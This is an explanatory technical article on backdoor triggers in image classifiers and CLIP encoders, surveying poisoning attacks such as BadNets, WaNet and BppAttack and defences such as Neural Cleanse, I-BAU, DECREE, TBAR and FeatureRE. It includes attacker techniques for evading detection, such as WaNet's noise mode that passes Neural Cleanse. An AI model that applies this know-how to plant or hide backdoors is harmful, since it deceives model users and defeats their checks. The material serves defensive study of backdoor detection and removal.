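# Reconstructing and unlearning backdoor triggers in the feature space of image classifiers

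## Backdoor triggers and how they are unlearned in pixel space

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "airplane". A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in that network. The classifier works normally on ordinary pictures, but if a picture contains a certain change, called the trigger, it returns a label the attacker chose beforehand, called the target label. The trigger can be a sticker in the corner, a photo filter, or a distortion too slight for most people to notice. Many papers call a backdoor a "Trojan".

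Testing a suspect model on ordinary pictures won't expose the backdoor, because the model classifies them correctly. Some defences instead search for a change to the input that activates the backdoor (trigger reconstruction), then fine-tune the model on pictures that carry the reconstructed trigger but keep their true labels (unlearning). The older methods describe a trigger in pixel space, by which pixels change and to what values. Since 2022, some researchers have described it in feature space, by the values it produces in a hidden layer of the network. The benefit of using feature space depends heavily on the kind of trigger and on how well the simpler pixel-space methods already work.

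### How a backdoor gets in, and what the defender has

Tianyu Gu and colleagues introduced the first backdoor attack on image classifiers, BadNets, in 2017, according to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021). They stamped a small pattern on some of the training images, changed those images' labels to the target label, and trained the classifier as usual. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, poisoning a tenth of the training images made the classifier assign the target label to images with the pattern more than 99% of the time.

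An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data or through a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with a finished model or swapping it for a malicious one before the user gets it. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), who introduced the feature-space method FeatureRE in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, point out that filtering the training data does nothing against a model that has already been tampered with when it arrives. Trigger reconstruction starts from the model alone, so it applies to both kinds of attack.

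The defender has full access to the model's weights and a clean set, which is a small collection of correctly labelled pictures without triggers. The clean set is far too small to train a good replacement from scratch. The defender doesn't know the trigger, the target label, or whether the model has a backdoor.

Benign accuracy (BA) and attack success rate (ASR) measure how well a defence works. *BppAttack* (Wang, Zhai and Ma, 2022) gives the usual definitions: BA is the share of clean test images that the model labels correctly, and ASR is the share of triggered images on which the attack works. A defence has to lower ASR without also lowering BA. In tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that one defence cut the ASR of a faint trigger from 100% to 12.6%, but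 accuracy fell from 85% to 43%, too low for the classifier to be usable. Zeng and colleagues treat an ASR near 10% on CIFAR-10 as chance level, since a model that guesses at random picks the target label that often. On GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes, chance is about 2.3%.

Most attacks are all-to-one, meaning every triggered picture gets the same label. In an all-to-all attack, triggered pictures from each class get a different label, usually the next one on the list. The model then has to recognise the true class before it can give the assigned label, so the ASR can't rise much above the benign accuracy.

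The models in these tests are mostly convolutional networks, whose early layers respond to edges and textures and whose later layers respond to more abstract content. Such a network can be split into a feature extractor, $A$, and a head, $B$. The feature extractor runs from the input picture, $x$, to a chosen hidden layer, by default the last convolutional one. The head runs from that layer to the labels, so the full model computes $B(A(x))$. Pixel-space methods describe the trigger as a change to $x$, and feature-space methods describe it as a change to $A(x)$.

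### The triggers

The BadNets trigger is a small patch of pixels that the attacker overwrites in a fixed place. For example, a white 4-by-4 square in the corner of a 32-by-32 image covers about 1.6% of its area.

In the blended attack, from *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), the attacker mixes a second image $t$ faintly into the original picture $x$ to produce $(1-\lambda)x + \lambda t$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the added image. One version uses a Hello Kitty cartoon. Another uses random noise, and achieved an ASR above 97% with 115 poisoned pictures. The SIG attack, from *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019), adds a sine wave that looks like soft stripes. The attacker adds it only to training pictures that already belong to the target class, so checking the labels reveals nothing wrong. At test time, the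 attacker can make the stripes more intense to strengthen the effect.

Photo filters recolour the picture. The usual test cases are Instagram's 1977, Kelvin and Moon filters.

A warp moves the content of a picture instead of adding anything to it. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) places a 4-by-4 grid of control points over the image, gives each point a small random displacement, and interpolates smoothly between them. Each pixel of the warped picture takes its colour from a slightly displaced spot in the original. The attacker generates these displacements once and applies them to every picture. When 40 people tried to tell triggered traffic signs from genuine ones, they were wrong 28% of the time with warps and at most 7.7% of the time with any of four older triggers.

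*Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, uses a separate trigger for each image. A second neural network generates each trigger from the image, and a penalty in training keeps the triggers from becoming alike. The attacker also trains the classifier to give the true label when an image carries a trigger made for another image. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 99.3% of the time when images carried their own triggers, and the model still gave the correct label 88.2% of the time when they carried triggers made for other images.

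That attacker controls the whole training run. In ISSBA, introduced in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020), the attacker only needs to contribute poisoned images. The attack borrows from steganography, the hiding of messages in pictures. An encoder network hides a short text string in each image as faint noise that covers the whole frame and depends on the image.

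BppAttack reduces the number of colours. At the default setting of five bits, each colour channel keeps 32 levels out of 256, and every value $v$ moves to the nearest level:

$$v' = \frac{\mathrm{round}(v/255 \times 31)}{31}\times 255$$

A pixel value of 100 becomes about 98.7, and 104 becomes about 106.9. No value moves by much more than 4. Dithering then spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels, which prevents visible bands. In a test like the WaNet one, people were wrong 49.4% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

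| Trigger | Which pixels change | Same pattern on every picture? |
|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | A few, in one place | Yes |
| Blended image | All | Yes |
| Sinusoidal signal (SIG) | Nearly all | Yes |
| Photo filter | Nearly all | No: one recolouring rule, but the change depends on the colours present |
| Warp (WaNet) | Nearly all, except in flat areas | No: one set of displacements, but the change depends on the content |
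| Input-aware | Those under a mask | No: a network draws a new pattern each time |
| ISSBA | All | No: a network hides new noise each time |
| Colour quantization (BppAttack) | Nearly all | No: one rounding rule, but the change depends on the values present |

### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard pixel-space method, which treats a backdoor as a shortcut to the target label. Suppose someone wants a single stamp that makes the model classify every picture as an airplane. With a clean model, the stamp has to be big because it has to cover up whatever was there. (When Nguyen and Tran ran the method on a clean CIFAR-10 model for their warp paper, the stamp even came out with the rough shape of an airplane.) If the model has a patch backdoor with "airplane" as the target label, a stamp the size of the patch is enough. So the defender looks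 for a label that requires a suspiciously small stamp.

A stamp has two parts. The pattern $\Delta$ holds a colour for every pixel, and the mask $m$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel that sets how strongly the pattern replaces the original. For the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, and colour channel $c$:

$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}$$

Where the mask is 0 the picture stays as it was, and where it is 1 the pattern takes over completely. For a candidate target label $y_t$, the defender adjusts mask and pattern by gradient descent to minimise, over the clean pictures,

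$$\ell\big(y_t,\,f(x')\big) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} m_{i,j}$$

The first term is small when the model $f$ gives stamped pictures the label $y_t$. The second, the size penalty, is the sum of the mask's entries (its L1 norm), which is 16 for a 4-by-4 patch at full strength. The search adjusts the weight $\lambda$ so that the stamp shrinks while still producing the label $y_t$ on more than 99% of the pictures.

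The defender repeats this for every label, which gives one stamp per label. Some stamps will be smaller than others in any model, so the defender needs a rule for deciding which are suspiciously small. Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few odd values can't distort. For example, if seven labels had mask sizes of 12, 60, 66, 70, 74, 80 and 85, the median would be 70. The distances from it would be 58, 10, 4, 0, 4, 10 and 15, with a median of 10. Multiplying that by the usual constant, 1.4826, gives 14.8. The first label's anomaly index is then 58/14.8, or about 3.9. The method flags any label that has an index above 2 and a mask smaller than the median, so it flags only the first label. The other labels all have indices of about 1 or less.

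Wang and colleagues tried Neural Cleanse on six backdoored models. Four had BadNets patches, and two had triggers from the later Trojan Attack, in which the attacker designs the trigger to excite particular neurons and then retrains the model around it. All six scored above 3, and their clean counterparts all scored below 2. In a face recognition model with 1,283 labels, the test flagged the backdoor's target label but also wrongly flagged 23 others. The full scan of that model took 5.2 hours on one graphics card of the time, though dropping unpromising labels early cut this to 1.3 hours.

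To unlearn the backdoor, the defender takes a tenth of the original training data, adds the recovered trigger to a fifth of those pictures, keeps all labels correct, and trains the model for only one pass. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) of the attacker's real trigger before and after unlearning. It also includes two comparison runs, one in which the defender has the real trigger and one that uses only clean pictures.

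| Model | ASR before | Recovered stamp | Real trigger | Clean pictures only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, patch | 99.90% | 0.57% | 0.29% | 93.37% |
| GTSRB, patch | 97.40% | 0.14% | 0.19% | 95.69% |
| YouTube Face, patch | 97.20% | 6.70% | 0.0% | 95.10% |
| PubFig (faces), patch | 97.03% | 6.09% | 1.41% | 93.30% |
| Trojan Square | 99.90% | 3.70% | 0.0% | 10.91% |
| Trojan Watermark | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

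The last column shows that more training on clean pictures leaves the four BadNets backdoors almost untouched, so removing them must depend on the recovered stamp. The two Trojan models are weaker evidence for the stamp, since clean training alone removes most or all of the backdoor's effect. Accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points, with the largest drop on the traffic signs, and it rose in several models.

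### The case for staying with pixels

These results make a good case for the pixel view, and any more elaborate method has to improve on them. The pixel method works on patches, and it needs only a short formula with a mask and a pattern, not a second neural network. A person can also inspect the output. In the four BadNets models, the recovered stamp was in the same place as the attacker's white square, though slightly smaller and with some colours off. Someone who sees a small bright square in the corner of every "speed limit" stamp learns something about the attack that they couldn't learn from a score.

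Neural Cleanse also worked against patch triggers when Zeng and colleagues, who had a rival method, retested it in 2021 on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 clean images. The attack success rate of a BadNets patch fell from 98.3% to 8.8%, which is chance level, while accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 83.4%.

In the same retest, Neural Cleanse struggled with triggers that cover the whole image. It left an ASR of 34.0% against a blended Hello Kitty and 46.9% against a smooth pattern. The mask-and-pattern formula can represent a blended image, with the same small mask value at every pixel, so the problem is probably the size penalty. A blend at 10% strength over a 32-by-32 picture has a mask size of about 102, compared with 16 for the little square, so the penalty favors something more compact that only partly overlaps with the real trigger. Large triggers had also caused problems in the original Neural Cleanse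 experiments. Once the white square on the traffic signs grew past 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the picture, its target label no longer stood out from the rest.

Neural Cleanse barely weakened an all-to-all attack, which succeeded 85.0% of the time before unlearning and 82.9% after. The method searches for a pattern that sends every image to one label, but an all-to-all attack has no such pattern because its trigger sends cats and trucks to different labels. Neural Cleanse also needs a fair number of clean images. A Trojan watermark attack still succeeded 25.7% of the time after unlearning with 500 clean images, and 99.9% of the time with 100.

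### I-BAU: train against the worst perturbation

Zeng and colleagues' own method, I-BAU, drops the scan over labels. Their reasoning is that the defender doesn't need to know where the trigger sends pictures. It's enough to find one change that makes the model wrong about as many pictures as possible, then to train until that change does no harm. In symbols, with $\theta$ for the model's weights and $(x_1,y_1)$ to $(x_n,y_n)$ for the clean set:

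$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le C}\ H(\delta,\theta),\qquad H(\delta,\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

The perturbation $\delta$ is a grid of numbers added to the pixels, $C$ caps its overall size, and $L$ is the model's error on the correct label. Adversarial training, the common defence against small malicious changes to inputs, is much the same but finds a separate perturbation for each image. Here a single $\delta$ has to fool the model on the whole clean set, as a backdoor trigger would.

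The obvious way to solve this is to alternate between finding the worst $\delta$ for the current model and training the model against that $\delta$. Zeng and colleagues tried this 20 times with an existing algorithm for universal perturbations. The ASR fell slowly and erratically, and varied a lot between runs. They give two reasons. The existing algorithm adds up perturbations made for single images, and these can cancel out. More fundamentally, alternating is only justified if each search finds the worst $\delta$, and a few steps of gradient ascent on a neural network don't find it.

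I-BAU still alternates, but it accounts for the fact that the worst perturbation moves when the weights move. In each round $\delta$ starts at zero and takes several steps uphill. Then the weights change according to

$$\nabla_\theta H + \Big(\frac{d\delta}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_\delta H$$

The first term is the ordinary gradient with $\delta$ held fixed. The second accounts for how $\delta$ would change with the weights. I-BAU estimates that change from second derivatives, using an iterative solver to avoid building very large matrices. The second term would be zero at an exact maximum inside the cap, where $\nabla_\delta H$ vanishes, but it matters in practice because the search never quite reaches the maximum.

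On CIFAR-10, this method took an average of 6.8 seconds to reduce a one-target backdoor's success rate below 20%, compared with 385 seconds for Neural Cleanse. It also worked against the all-to-all attack. However, it gives the defender less to inspect, because the perturbation changes from round to round and doesn't identify a target label. It is still strictly a pixel-space method because it applies the same pattern to every picture, exactly as a sine-wave trigger does.

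### Why a warp escapes one fixed pattern

A warp can't be reproduced by adding the same $\delta$ to every picture. For example, a warp that shifts everything one pixel to the right turns the single-row picture (0, 9, 0, 0) into (0, 0, 9, 0), and (0, 0, 9, 0) into (0, 0, 0, 9). The changes are (0, −9, 9, 0) and (0, 0, −9, 9). The same warp changes the third pixel by +9 in one picture and −9 in the other, so no single $\delta$ can match both. The best compromise is the average, (0, −4.5, 0, 4.5). Adding it to the first picture gives (0, 4.5, 0, 4.5), which has two half-bright dots and nothing at the third pixel, where the shifted dot belongs.

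The mask and pattern of Neural Cleanse cannot reproduce the warp either. In that formula, each new pixel depends only on the old value of the same pixel, by the same rule in every picture. Both rows have a 0 in fourth place, so any mask and pattern must give them the same fourth pixel, but the warp gives one a 0 and the other a 9.

Filters and colour quantization depart from the formula more mildly. A simple filter may well compute each new pixel from that pixel's old colour alone, as quantization does. But the formula requires the new value to be a straight-line function of the old one, whereas the filter applies a curve and quantization applies a step function.

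So one stamp can't copy a warp, but a stamp can still set off some warp backdoors. When Nguyen and Tran trained WaNet models in the ordinary way, with clean and warped pictures only, Neural Cleanse flagged them as backdoored. The stamp it recovered was a scatter of isolated points. The models had learned some pixel-level artefacts of the warping rather than the warp itself, and a stamp can imitate those artefacts.

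To close this gap, Nguyen and Tran added a noise mode, in which about a fifth of the training pictures get a randomly disturbed version of the warp and keep their true labels. Because the artefacts then also occur in pictures without the trigger, the model can't use them as a signal and has to learn the exact displacements. With this mode, WaNet models passed Neural Cleanse on all four datasets, with an anomaly index below 2, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10 they scored even lower than clean models. Whether a pixel search finds a warp backdoor therefore depends on how the attacker trained the model as well as on the warp. Input-aware triggers also pass Neural Cleanse, for a related reason. The attacker has trained the model to ignore any pattern that doesn't belong to the picture, so no small universal stamp works.

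ABS, a scanner that Yingqi Liu and colleagues published in 2019, was an early attempt to reconstruct filter triggers as well as patches. It stimulates neurons one at a time to find those that can force a label, then builds candidate triggers from them. *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) credits the ABS paper with introducing filters as triggers, but groups ABS with the methods that assume a static pattern in pixel space, and says that such methods fail to generalise to filters and warps.

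### Pixel-space reconstruction in current use

Even so, the mask and pattern are still used, partly because the idea carries over to models without a list of labels. CLIP, an OpenAI model from 2021, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder that turn pictures and captions into vectors, or embeddings, in a shared space. To classify a picture, the user writes a caption for each class and picks the one whose embedding is nearest to the picture's. Neural Cleanse can't scan the encoder itself, which has no labels. It can scan a classifier built on top of the encoder, but Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, found that this works only if the attacker's target is among the classes. In their example, the anomaly index was 2.18 on the one task that contained the target, and 1.23 and 1.49 on two tasks that didn't.

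Feng and colleagues' own method, DECREE, looks for a different symptom, which is that a backdoored encoder gives all triggered pictures nearly the same embedding. Across 1,024 CIFAR-10 pictures, adding the trigger raised the average cosine similarity between embeddings (1 means the same direction) from 0.24 to 0.99 in a backdoored encoder, but only from 0.22 to 0.29 in a clean one. DECREE therefore searches for the smallest mask and pattern that make the embeddings of stamped pictures nearly identical, which requires no target label. It uses the same stamping formula as Neural Cleanse, in different notation, and also assumes a static trigger that works on every picture. Researchers still use DECREE as a baseline. In November 2026, *Poison-then-Hide* included a DECREE test that flags an encoder if a stamp with a mask size below 10% of the picture is enough to make the embeddings nearly identical.

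DECREE only detects. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, use it for removal, and they go about this in an unexpected direction. Their method, TBAR, first makes the backdoor stronger. The defender fine-tunes the suspect model on triggered pictures with the attacker's label, records how the weights moved, and then subtracts a multiple of that movement from the original weights:

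$$\theta_{\text{clean}} = \theta_{\text{backdoored}} - \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \theta_{\text{backdoored}})$$

This works if the backdoor and the model's ordinary skills occupy separate directions in weight space. The "linear decomposition" in the paper's title refers to this separation, and the paper reports evidence that it largely holds in CLIP.

If the defender doesn't know the trigger, DECREE supplies a substitute. The defender stamps clean pictures with the recovered pattern and takes whichever of the 1,000 ImageNet classes the model assigns to them as the target label. The defender then raises $\alpha$ until the substitute trigger stops working, and continues a little further, typically for ten steps, as long as accuracy holds. Abdelraheem and colleagues added the extra steps because the ASR of the real trigger kept falling after the substitute had stopped working, so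 the two triggers overlap but aren't identical.

The next table gives accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) for the smaller of the two CLIP models. Gradient ascent is a cruder form of unlearning that pushes the model away from the attacker's label. CleanCLIP is a defence that fine-tunes the model on 100,000 clean captioned images.

| Trigger | Backdoored | TBAR with DECREE | Gradient ascent with DECREE | CleanCLIP |
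|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 61.69% / 84.48% | 60.29% / 0.33% | 60.41% / 8.30% | 51.41% / 4.11% |
| Blended noise | 61.39% / 99.67% | 55.56% / 0.90% | 56.92% / 76.40% | 51.02% / 0.05% |
| Warp | 61.32% / 93.12% | 56.85% / 0.64% | 60.22% / 35.67% | 51.09% / 0.04% |

CleanCLIP lowers the attack success rate (ASR) slightly more than TBAR does on two of the three triggers, but it reduces accuracy by about ten points each time, compared with one to six points for TBAR.

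The warp row shows that pixel reconstruction can be useful against warps. A static stamp was enough to find a direction in the weights that removed a WaNet backdoor almost completely. The model may have learned the artefacts that Nguyen and Tran ran into instead of the warp itself, which would leave it open to a pixel search. Another possible explanation is that weight editing works better with a rough substitute for the trigger than ordinary unlearning does. Gradient ascent with the same stamp left an ASR of 36%, which gives this second explanation some support.

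On the larger CLIP model, the order reversed. The ASR fell to 0.00% for the warp and 1.20% for the blended noise, but was still 15.28% for the plain patch. A fourth attack, BadCLIP, which optimises its patch against CLIP, has no result with a reconstructed trigger on either model because DECREE fails to detect it. When Abdelraheem and colleagues gave TBAR the real BadCLIP trigger on the larger model, the ASR dropped from 99.97% to 0.14%.

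## FeatureRE: the trigger as fixed values in a few hidden features

A warping trigger changes every picture differently, yet a backdoored classifier gives all the warped pictures the same label. The network must therefore turn these different changes into one answer somewhere between the pixels and the label, and FeatureRE, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, searches for the trigger there. They claim that triggered pictures share nearly the same values on a small set of hidden activations, whatever else the pictures show. FeatureRE finds such a set and then repairs the model by reversing the sign of those activations.

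### The hyperplane claim

Suppose the feature extractor $A$ turns each picture into three numbers, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$. The head $B$ scores the picture's true class as $a_1$ and the target label as $a_2 + 2a_3$, and the model predicts whichever scores higher. A clean picture with features (3, 1, 0) scores 3 against 1, so the model classifies it correctly. A trigger that sets $a_3$ to 4 changes the features to (3, 1, 4) and the scores to 3 against 9, so the model predicts the target label. Another picture, with features (5, 2, 0), becomes (5, 2, 4) and scores 5 against 10. The features of the two triggered pictures still differ in $a_1$ and $a_2$, but both lie on the plane $a_3 = 4$.

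Real models have far more features, but the head can be almost this simple. The research group's code for the method, RUSSS's *FeatureRE* (2022), includes a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network. For a CIFAR-10 picture, its last convolutional layer outputs 512 maps of 4 by 4 values, or 8,192 activations. The head averages each map and computes every label's score as a weighted sum of the 512 averages. A trigger that fixes 5% of the activations fixes about 410 of them. Wang and colleagues call any flat region of this kind a hyperplane, although strictly a hyperplane has exactly one dimension fewer than the space around it.

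The idea began with pixels. In *Training with More Confidence*, a companion paper by four of the five FeatureRE researchers, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2022) consider an input with only three values. A trigger that overwrites the third value with a constant moves every input onto one plane. Conversely, if the model gives every input on such a plane the same label, that constant is a trigger. They prove more generally that if a trigger made of a mask and a pattern always works and no other trigger exists, the triggered pictures correspond to exactly one flat region.

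That theorem applies only when the mask is at full strength. A 10% blend keeps 90% of each pixel's old value, so blended pictures don't share any pixel values, and neither do warped ones. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the triggers that require a feature-space method.

For those, Wang and colleagues argue that the attacker needs the trigger to work on any picture, so once the network detects it, the network must return the target label regardless of the other features. They conclude that the backdoor's activations are "orthogonal" to the rest, meaning that changing one group doesn't affect the other, and that triggered pictures therefore form a hyperplane.

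This argument doesn't fully establish its conclusion. In the three-feature example, the clean picture (3, 1, 0) gets the target label as soon as $a_3$ rises above 1. A trigger that set $a_3$ to 4 in one picture and 9 in another would work just as well, but the two pictures wouldn't share a plane. The attack works whenever $a_3$ is high enough, so only an experiment can show whether its values are also nearly equal.

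The companion paper gives a reason to expect the backdoor region to have a straight boundary. Most image classifiers use an activation function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers alone. If a trigger makes all of a layer's inputs to ReLU positive, the layer acts as a linear function. To check this, Wang, Ding and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model with a method that confines the backdoor to known neurons. Those neurons moved into the positive range on pictures with the trigger but not on clean pictures. Neurons in a clean model didn't do so on either kind of picture. This does less to explain why the activations would take the same values.

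Later theory also supports the looser version. In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) describe a hyperplane that separates backdoor behaviour from clean behaviour in the model's decision space, and they found that it forms early in training. A CIFAR-10 model with a BadNets backdoor reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% after 10 passes over the training data, when its accuracy was still 71%. Their linearity score for the backdoor was already 0.99 and stayed there through pass 100. They use "orthogonality" differently, to describe the angle between the weight gradients of the backdoor task and the clean task. This angle was 72 degrees early in training and 79 at the end, and they count about 70 degrees as orthogonal for a deep network.

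Neither version holds for every attack. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) cites two attacks that other researchers designed as counterexamples to clean separation in feature space. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) tested attacks with a feature mask and found prominent backdoor features for WaNet, input-aware triggers and BppAttack, but fainter ones for several newer attacks.

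### The picture from six attacks

Wang and colleagues tested their claim by plotting the features of six backdoored ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10. The attacks were BadNets, a photo filter, WaNet, the input-aware attack, SIG, and a clean-label attack. The last two alter only training pictures from the target class.

A plot can't show 8,192 dimensions, so they reduced them to three. The two horizontal axes are the directions in which the features of ordinary pictures vary most. For the vertical axis, they fed the model pictures carrying the real trigger and used SHAP, a technique that estimates how much each part of a model contributes to an output, to rank the neurons by their importance to the backdoor. They kept the top 3% and plotted the overall size of those activations:

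$$z = \lVert m \odot A(x') \rVert$$

Here $x'$ is a triggered picture and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The feature mask $m$ has a 1 for each neuron that was kept and a 0 for the others. In all six plots, most of the triggered pictures sit at a similar height and form a flat sheet, while the clean pictures don't.

The plots are good evidence that the trigger has a similar overall effect on very different pictures, and notably, warps and input-aware triggers give the same result as a patch. They are weaker evidence for the full claim, because the vertical axis reduces the top 3% of activations, roughly 246 values, to a single length. The pairs (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have length 5 without sharing a value, so pictures at the same height don't have to lie on the same hyperplane. Wang and colleagues don't report a number for how flat the sheets are or for how many triggered pictures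 fall outside them. Since they chose the neurons using the real trigger, the plots show that such neurons exist, but not whether a defender could find them.

### How the search works

Neural Cleanse has natural limits on its search, since pixel values run from 0 to 255 and a patch is small. Hidden activations have no such limits, so a naive search over them is useless. In the three-feature example, setting $a_3$ to 1,000 forces the second label on practically any picture. This would also work on a clean model with the same head, because every label has some features that raise its score. Values that force a label are therefore evidence of a backdoor only if some small change to a picture can produce them.

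FeatureRE handles this by searching the input space and the feature space at once. It trains a U-Net, a neural network that takes a picture and returns another of the same size, to imitate the attacker's trigger. Unlike a fixed stamp, a U-Net can recolour the picture, move its content, or add a pattern that depends on what the picture shows. For a picture $x$, the U-Net $F$ returns the transformed picture $F(x)$, whose features are $A(F(x))$.

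Alongside the U-Net, FeatureRE searches for a feature mask, $m$, that marks which activations carry the backdoor. The trigger pattern, $t$, comes from the other two. It is the average of the masked features, $m \odot A(F(x))$, over the transformed pictures. For a candidate target label $y_t$, the search minimises

$$\ell\Big(y_t,\; B\big((1-m)\odot A(x) + m\odot t\big)\Big)$$

This is the Neural Cleanse formula applied to the hidden layer. It takes the features of an ordinary picture, replaces those selected by the mask with the pattern's values, and passes the result to the head. In the three-feature example, the correct mask would be (0, 0, 1) and the correct pattern (0, 0, 4).

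Three limits keep the search from finding meaningless solutions:

| What the search limits | Default limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared difference between $F(x)$ and $x$ | 0.15 | Attackers want triggered pictures to look ordinary |
| Standard deviation of each masked activation across transformed pictures | 0.25 | Triggered pictures should lie close to one hyperplane |
| Size of the mask | 5% of the features | The backdoor should occupy a small part of the layer |

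The image limit applies to pixels after the usual rescaling. On CIFAR-10, it allows a typical change of about 20 brightness levels out of 255. BppAttack needs much less than that, but a strong colour filter could exceed the limit, and then the U-Net can only imitate the filter weakly.

The limit on spread builds the stricter version of the hyperplane claim into the search, with some slack, though the attack itself only needs the looser version. Three transformed pictures with $a_3$ values of 3.8, 4.0 and 4.2 would meet the limit, but values of 2, 4 and 6 would exceed it, even if all three pictures got the target label.

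For each candidate, the search runs for up to 400 rounds, each starting with a batch of up to 128 clean pictures. FeatureRE first fixes the mask and adjusts the U-Net to lower the loss, adding a penalty if the image change or the spread is over its limit. Then it keeps the U-Net fixed and adjusts the mask, with a penalty if the mask is too big. The penalty weights change during the search, as in Neural Cleanse, until the solution is within the limits.

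Finally, if overwriting the masked features makes the model assign the candidate label to more than 80% of the pictures, FeatureRE flags the model as backdoored and records the label as a target.

The published algorithm repeats this process for every pair of source class and target label, or 90 pairs for ten classes, so that it can handle all-to-all attacks. To save time, Wang and colleagues use the scheduler from K-Arm, an earlier pixel-space method, which spends most of the effort on the labels that look most promising. They also add a separate published test to distinguish planted backdoors from universal adversarial patterns, which fool a model without having been planted. This test supplements the 80% threshold in protecting clean models from false alarms.

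The released code departs from this description in several places. RUSSS starts with 100 warm-up rounds that use no mask and train the U-Net until the whole model gives the transformed pictures the target label. In the main search, the code combines the masked features of each transformed picture with the remaining features of a randomly chosen clean picture, instead of inserting the average pattern. This directly tests the claim that the two groups of features don't affect each other, because the trigger has to work alongside features from a different picture.

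The code also penalises the U-Net if the transformed pictures have features similar to those of the target class. Without this penalty, the U-Net could succeed by making every picture look slightly like the target class, such as an airplane. Some defaults also differ from the paper's, so rerunning the code with them tests a slightly different method. The mask covers 3% of the features instead of 5%, and the limit on spread is 1 instead of 0.25, although the sample command for repairing a model sets the mask back to 5%.

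### What counts as success

The 80% test inserts the masked features into the features of an ordinary picture and checks the head's output. It doesn't run the transformed picture through the model, which could give a different result.

Suppose the U-Net turns the picture with features (3, 1, 0) into one with features (9, 1, 2). The model still classifies the transformed picture correctly, with scores of 9 against 5. But if 2 is also the average value of $a_3$ over the transformed pictures, the test copies it into the original features, which gives (3, 1, 2) and scores of 3 against 5. The test counts this as a success.

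The whole model can also give the target label when the test counts a failure. A U-Net that wiped out most of the picture's content might produce the features (0, 1, 0.5), and the whole model would then score the target class 2 and the true class 0. But inserting only the 0.5 into the original features gives the true class 3 and the target class 2, so the test counts a failure. This is sensible because the label changed mainly through the loss of the true class's features. Measuring success in the head isolates the effect of the masked activations, and the repair depends only on those.

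This matters more to a defender who wants to use the transformed pictures for unlearning, because training a model to classify $F(x)$ correctly teaches it little if it already does so. A high success rate in FeatureRE's test doesn't rule that out. Neither does the warm-up, since the U-Net keeps changing for hundreds of rounds afterwards. Wang and colleagues compared real and reconstructed triggers on nine pictures for a filter, a blended image and SIG, and the features looked close. However, *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) later reported a wide gap for input-aware triggers.

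### The repair: flipping signs

Once it has a mask, FeatureRE repairs the model by reversing the sign of every masked activation:

$$\mathrm{Flip}(a)_i = \begin{cases} -a_i & \text{if the mask includes feature } i\\ \phantom{-}a_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The repaired model computes $B(\mathrm{Flip}(A(x)))$. In the three-feature example, the triggered picture (3, 1, 4) becomes (3, 1, −4). The true class still scores 3, but the target label scores 1 − 8 = −7, so the trigger now lowers the score of the label it was meant to produce. The clean picture (3, 1, 0) is unchanged because its third feature is 0, and it still scores 3 for the true class and 1 for the target label.

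Setting $a_3$ to zero would also have fixed the triggered picture, with scores of 3 against 1. The released code includes that option but uses the flip. One advantage of flipping is that if the mask covers only part of the backdoor, the flipped activations can cancel out the ones the mask missed, while zeros can't. The trigger's effect also doesn't have to be identical on every picture, since flipping turns any large positive $a_3$ into a large negative one. So the repair relies only on the looser version of the hyperplane claim.

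Flipping can also make the model misclassify clean pictures. Suppose ordinary pictures of the target class also activate $a_3$, and one of them has the features (1, 2, 1). The model labels it correctly, by 4 to 1. After the flip, the target label scores 2 − 2 = 0 and loses. In the ResNet-18 from the code, a ReLU comes right before the split, so the activations are never negative. Flipping the positive ones therefore gives the head negative inputs, which it never received in training. The method is safe only if the masked features contribute little to the classification of clean pictures.

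In the code, each mask value $m_i$ is between 0 and 1, and the flip multiplies the corresponding activation by $1-2m_i$. A mask value of 1 flips the activation's sign, 0.5 sets the activation to zero, and 0 leaves it unchanged.

FeatureRE reconstructs a trigger but does no unlearning. RUSSS freezes all of the classifier's weights and trains only the U-Net and the mask. The backdoor stays in the weights, and the flip blocks it each time the model runs. If someone copies the weights without the flip, the backdoor works again.

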